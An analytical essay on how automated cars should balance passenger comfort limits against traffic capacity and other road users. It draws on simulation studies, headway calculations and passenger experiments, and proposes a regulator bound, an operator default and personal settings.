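Even if a car has learned its passenger's limits perfectly, there may be good reasons not to follow them. The simplest argument for following them anyway has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The passenger bears the motion.
2. People are the best judges of their own comfort.
3. So the passenger's limit should govern how the car drives.

The case for relying only on the passenger's judgment of comfort is convincing for a healthy adult alone on an empty road. Nobody else feels the braking, and an engineer can't overrule the passenger's judgment that a stop was unpleasant. But on a busy road, other people bear some of the effects, such as delays. Passengers' judgments are also a doubtful guide when they can't say how they feel or have never tried a different ride.

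### Effects on other road users

Le Vine, Zolfaghari and Polak (2015) simulated what would happen to traffic if automated cars rode as smoothly as trains. Greater Auckland's *driverless cars to increase congestion* (2015) describes their model of a four-way urban intersection where a quarter of the vehicles were driverless. In some scenarios the driverless cars sped up and braked like light rail, and in others like high-speed rail, which is gentler.

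The light-rail limits were probably close to those in a table in *Behavioural Parameters for Connected and Automated Vehicles within the LEVITATE Project* (Chaudhry, Sha and colleagues, 2021), which draws on the 2015 study and several others. The table lists light-rail limits of 1.34 m/s² for speeding up and braking and 1.47 m/s² for cornering. Its values for a typical human-driven car are 2.47 m/s² for speeding up, 3.27 m/s² for braking and 4.10 m/s² for cornering.

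The researchers also tried changes such as longer yellow lights and longer following distances, which gave 16 scenarios. They simulated an hour of traffic 100 times for each scenario and compared the average delay and capacity with results for human drivers alone. Congestion was worse in all 16. Viewpoint Vancouver's *Another Unexpected Consequence of Driverless Cars* (2015) quotes their conclusion that the trade-off between comfort and capacity was greater with the high-speed-rail limits.

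Slow starts explain part of the loss. A car that accelerates to 50 km/h at 1.34 instead of 2.47 m/s² loses about 2.4 s, and so does everyone stuck behind it. If cars normally cross the stop line 2 s apart, roughly one fewer gets through the green light. At 0.55 m/s², the high-speed-rail limit in a later paper by Le Vine, the delay is nearly 10 s, so about five fewer cars get through.

The simulation had no pedestrians, who would probably have added to the delays, and Le Vine accepted that congestion might ease once every car was automated. Car passengers may not need such a gentle ride, since participants in Horn and colleagues' real-car study liked braking that peaked at 1.5 m/s². The capacity loss therefore comes from making cars ride like trains, and a comfortable car might delay other drivers much less.

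The later paper gives a far more dramatic result for motorways. Le Vine, Kong and colleagues (2017), in *Vehicle automation and freeway ‘pipeline’ capacity*, calculated how far apart automated cars must be if each has to avoid hitting the one ahead when it suddenly brakes. The minimum time between the fronts of two cars is:

*H* = *t* + *v*/(2*a*<sub>f</sub>) + *L*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*<sub>l</sub>)

Here *v* is the speed of both cars, *t* is the reaction time (0.4 s) and *L* is the length of the car ahead (5.8 m). The car ahead brakes at *a*<sub>l</sub> = 8.6 m/s², and the one behind at *a*<sub>f</sub>. At 70 mph (113 km/h), a following car that can brake at 5 m/s² needs a headway of 1.9 s, so a lane carries 1,893 cars an hour. If it must never brake harder than 0.55 m/s², it needs about 27 s, and the lane carries 132.

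This collapse occurs only because the comfort limit applies in emergencies too, so the calculation is not an argument for harsher everyday driving.

Comfortable following distances are harder to reconcile with traffic flow, because cars keep them all the time. In the 2017 experiment by Siebert and colleagues, a time gap of 1.7 s would have satisfied half the comfort group, and a gap of 2.4 s would have satisfied about five people in six. With cars 4.5 m long travelling at 50 km/h, a lane carries about 1,780 cars an hour at the shorter gap and 1,320 at the longer one, a reduction of about a quarter.

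Passengers' and pedestrians' interests may conflict less than passengers' usual braking limits suggest. In *Balancing comfort and efficiency*, Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge (2026) tested 41 passengers in a real automated car that braked at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m/s². The passengers generally preferred the two gentler rates but accepted 3.5 m/s² when a pedestrian appeared more unexpectedly. From 50 km/h, a car stops in 28 m at 3.5 m/s², compared with 64 m at 1.5 m/s².

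Yielding out of courtesy differs from yielding for safety because nobody is in danger. One expert in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) advised against yielding unnecessarily if this could confuse or unsettle passengers. That advice might leave someone standing in the rain to give a passenger a smoother ride.

An automated car can make a cyclist uncomfortable by overtaking too closely to save its passenger time, or by following for too long. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) simulated a car behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road with a no-overtaking line. It scored four possible paths for a policymaker who cares about lane rules, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants enough room and doesn't want a car close behind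 for long. When all three had equal weight, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest, but other weights favoured other paths.

The researchers wrote the scoring formulas themselves, so the result can't establish what cyclists prefer. To stop the car from ignoring anyone, they multiplied each score by a factor that falls to zero if any party's weight is zero. But the factor is the same for every path, so it can't change which path is chosen when everyone has some weight. It shows the designer when the weights are lopsided but doesn't give the cyclist more room.

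### Is the passenger the best judge?

People know better than anyone else how a ride felt, but they are less good at predicting how a future ride will feel, which they must do to set a limit in advance. Many of the students Basu and colleagues tested, for example, preferred a driving style that differed from their own but believed it was their own.

First-time riders have the least experience to judge comfort by. In a shuttle experiment by Paddeu and colleagues, participants rated comfort and trust higher afterwards than they had expected to, especially if they drove a car every day. A nervous new rider might therefore choose a slower ride than necessary.

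Stated preferences can also change quickly. In *User-Driven Adaptation* (2024), only 7 of 20 people reported identical preferences before and after a route-choice experiment, though even a tiny change counted. Their statements were still useful, because on one map the route based on them agreed with the route from the learning software in 17 of 20 cases.

Children are often prone to motion sickness, but they may not realise that the car's braking is making them feel ill, or that the car could brake differently. Nearly all the comfort experiments recruited adults, so any comfort limit set for children would be largely guesswork.

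A sleeping passenger can't report discomfort. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who dozed off on the way home and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door. His silence shouldn't count as approval of the car's driving. The limit he chose while awake is a better guide, perhaps with gentler cornering because he can't brace himself. Similarly, the setting a drunk passenger chose while sober should count for more than a sudden request to go faster.

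People may also adapt to a ride they would not have chosen. In the TNO experiment, people settled on a headway twice as long when the car started with a long one. Someone who depends on a harsh shuttle may stop noticing the jolts, or stop complaining because nothing changes. Philosophers call preferences that shrink to fit the available options adaptive preferences. They are a reason to let passengers try a gentler ride before asking them again, but they don't entitle an engineer to overrule passengers, since the engineer would only be guessing.

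### When passengers disagree

Suppose two people share a car, one with a braking limit of 0.9 m/s² and the other 1.8 m/s². Each objects to one in ten stops made at their own limit, and objects more often as braking gets harder, following the curve from the earlier personal-limit example. The trip has ten stops from 50 km/h, and the car speeds up again at the same rate as it brakes.

| Limit the car follows | Stops the sensitive rider objects to | Stops the tolerant rider objects to | Extra time compared with 1.8 m/s² |
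|---|---|---|---|
| The sensitive rider's, 0.9 m/s² | 10% | 1% | 77 s |
| The average, 1.35 m/s² | 30% | 3% | 26 s |
| The tolerant rider's, 1.8 m/s² | 62% | 10% | none |

Using the more sensitive rider's limit seems best here, because it spares someone about five unpleasant stops for a delay of only 77 s. The delay grows with the number of passengers. If personal limits followed the bell curve from the Swedish rail example, the lowest limit would average 0.76 m/s² among four random riders and 0.60 m/s² among eight. A full shuttle would be very slow, and some passengers might switch to private cars. Paddeu and colleagues cite modelling in which cheap automated travel could double a city's traffic, although widespread sharing would limit the increase.

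The sensitive rider still objects to nearly a third of the stops under the average, even though it looks fair. Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the tolerant rider claims a limit of 2.7 m/s², the average becomes 1.8, which is the limit that rider wanted.

Averaging the preferences that software has learned is even riskier. Mo and colleagues warn that the weights their software learned for one simulated passenger don't measure how much he cared about speed, acceleration and sickness. Averaging two people's weights could therefore combine numbers that don't mean the same thing.

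Letting the payer decide is simple, and it seems reasonable when friends share a taxi and differ only in taste, but it is a bad rule if the other passenger has a painful back. The payer may not even be in the car, as when an employer or a parent books the trip, and in a pooled taxi everyone pays, so the rule doesn't determine who decides.

A better rule is to protect whoever would be hurt most. If firm braking would cause one rider hours of pain, that matters more than the other's 77 s. If the sensitive rider only mildly dislikes firm braking and the other would miss the last train, the other's need could come first. To apply this rule, the car needs information about people's reasons as well as their limits, and people can exaggerate their reasons too.

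*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) proposes a method that could take reasons into account. Each person rates an option as positive, negative or neutral and gives arguments, which the software uses to choose between conflicting preferences. These three ratings are too crude for braking unless the options are specific, such as "gentle", "normal" and "brisk".

Research on shared automated rides hasn't settled how to combine passengers' comfort limits. *Quo-Vadis Multi-Agent Automotive Research?* (2025) describes a workshop where researchers discussed competing needs, using air conditioning in a shared car as an example. They concluded that models of several interacting people were still in development.

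*When Three Share the Ride* comes closer to the problem, though it measures trust instead of comfort. Twelve groups of three people took virtual-reality drives, and each person held down a button whenever they lost trust. In the calmer automated drive, each person held it for 5.6% of the time on average. A car that slowed whenever anyone pressed the button would slow for 5.6% to 16.7% of the time, depending on how much the presses overlapped. The participants also talked during the drives, so one person's doubts could have influenced the others. A private button would at least let someone ask for gentler braking without arguing with strangers.

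A pooled taxi operator can avoid much of the conflict by matching riders with similar comfort limits. People with unusually low limits would then wait longer for a match, so the operator should offer them a private ride at the shared price if the wait becomes unreasonable.

### A bound, a default and a personal setting

Regulators, operators and passengers can share control of comfort thresholds. Regulators can set a bound that rules out driving that endangers people, and the operator can set a default for the passenger population within it. Each passenger can then adjust the ride within a range around that default. None of these limits should prevent the car from braking hard in an emergency.

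The strongest objection to the bound is that it stops competent adults from choosing a ride that might harm nobody. For example, a belted passenger alone in a car may enjoy cornering at 4 m/s². The bound should therefore be strict only where a mistake could hurt someone who didn't choose the setting, such as a standing passenger or the driver behind. Elsewhere it can be loose, because the default will still keep the ride gentle for people who express no preference.

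Many passengers will never change the default setting, so an operator could claim to offer a free choice while deciding how almost everyone rides. Some default is necessary, because the car has to drive somehow before the passenger has expressed a preference. The operator should ask new riders a simple question about comfort, and check complaints separately for groups such as older and disabled people.

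Letting passengers adjust how a car drives can benefit them while harming other people. If thousands of cars started slightly more slowly, everyone's commute could get longer, and if thousands followed slightly more closely, the road could become more dangerous. Passengers can therefore have a wide choice over how hard the car corners, which mostly affects people in the car, but much less choice over following distance and the room the car leaves for cyclists.

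### Four test cases

Hirshfeld's balance tests suggest that the EU bound of 2.4 m/s² is too high to keep standing shuttle passengers steady, so the operator needs a much lower default whenever anyone is standing. A seated passenger in a hurry should not be able to raise that default. The arrangement protects standing passengers only if the operator is careful or the regulator tightens the bound.

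A late commuter alone in a robotaxi is an easier case. Raising the limit on acceleration and braking from 1.5 to 2.5 m/s² saves about 37 s over ten stops and starts from 50 km/h, unless the car only reaches the next red light sooner. The commuter can reasonably make that choice. But the car should refuse to follow closely or squeeze past a cyclist to save more time, because other people would bear the risk.

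If a child is travelling alone, the parent who booked the ride knows the child better than the operator does. But the parent doesn't feel the braking and may be in a hurry for the child to arrive. So the parent should be able to choose the default or a gentler ride, and the child should have an obvious button for slowing down or getting help. Neither should be able to make the ride harsher than the default. Some older children would find this limit annoying, and an operator could relax it for them as evidence about their comfort accumulates.

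The hardest case is a cautious rider who holds up traffic. A car that pulls away at 0.9 instead of 2.47 m/s² loses about 4.9 s by the time it reaches 50 km/h. Ten drivers stuck behind it lose up to 49 s in total at each green light. That delay is too much to ask for a slight preference, but reasonable if a normal start would hurt the passenger.

US law may not protect passengers who prefer slow driving. Le Vine and colleagues cite New York and California laws against impeding traffic, which allow slow driving when safety requires it. Driving slowly only for comfort might not qualify for that exception.

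Some cautious riders might be happier if the car kept up with traffic. In *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (2018), participants rated a car that matched the vehicles around it as safer and less frustrating for its passengers than one that didn't, and they were more willing to share the road with it. The sample was apparently only 12 people, so an operator should offer this kind of driving to cautious riders before assuming they will like it.

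For passengers who still want a very gentle ride, the car can take a quieter route or pull over to let a queue pass. In heavy traffic, it should drive more gently than its normal range only for passengers who say they need it because of something like pain or sickness. They shouldn't have to describe an illness to a taxi company, so a box marked "I need a gentler ride", with no request for proof, would be enough. A few people would tick it without needing to, but the drivers behind them would lose only a few seconds at each light.
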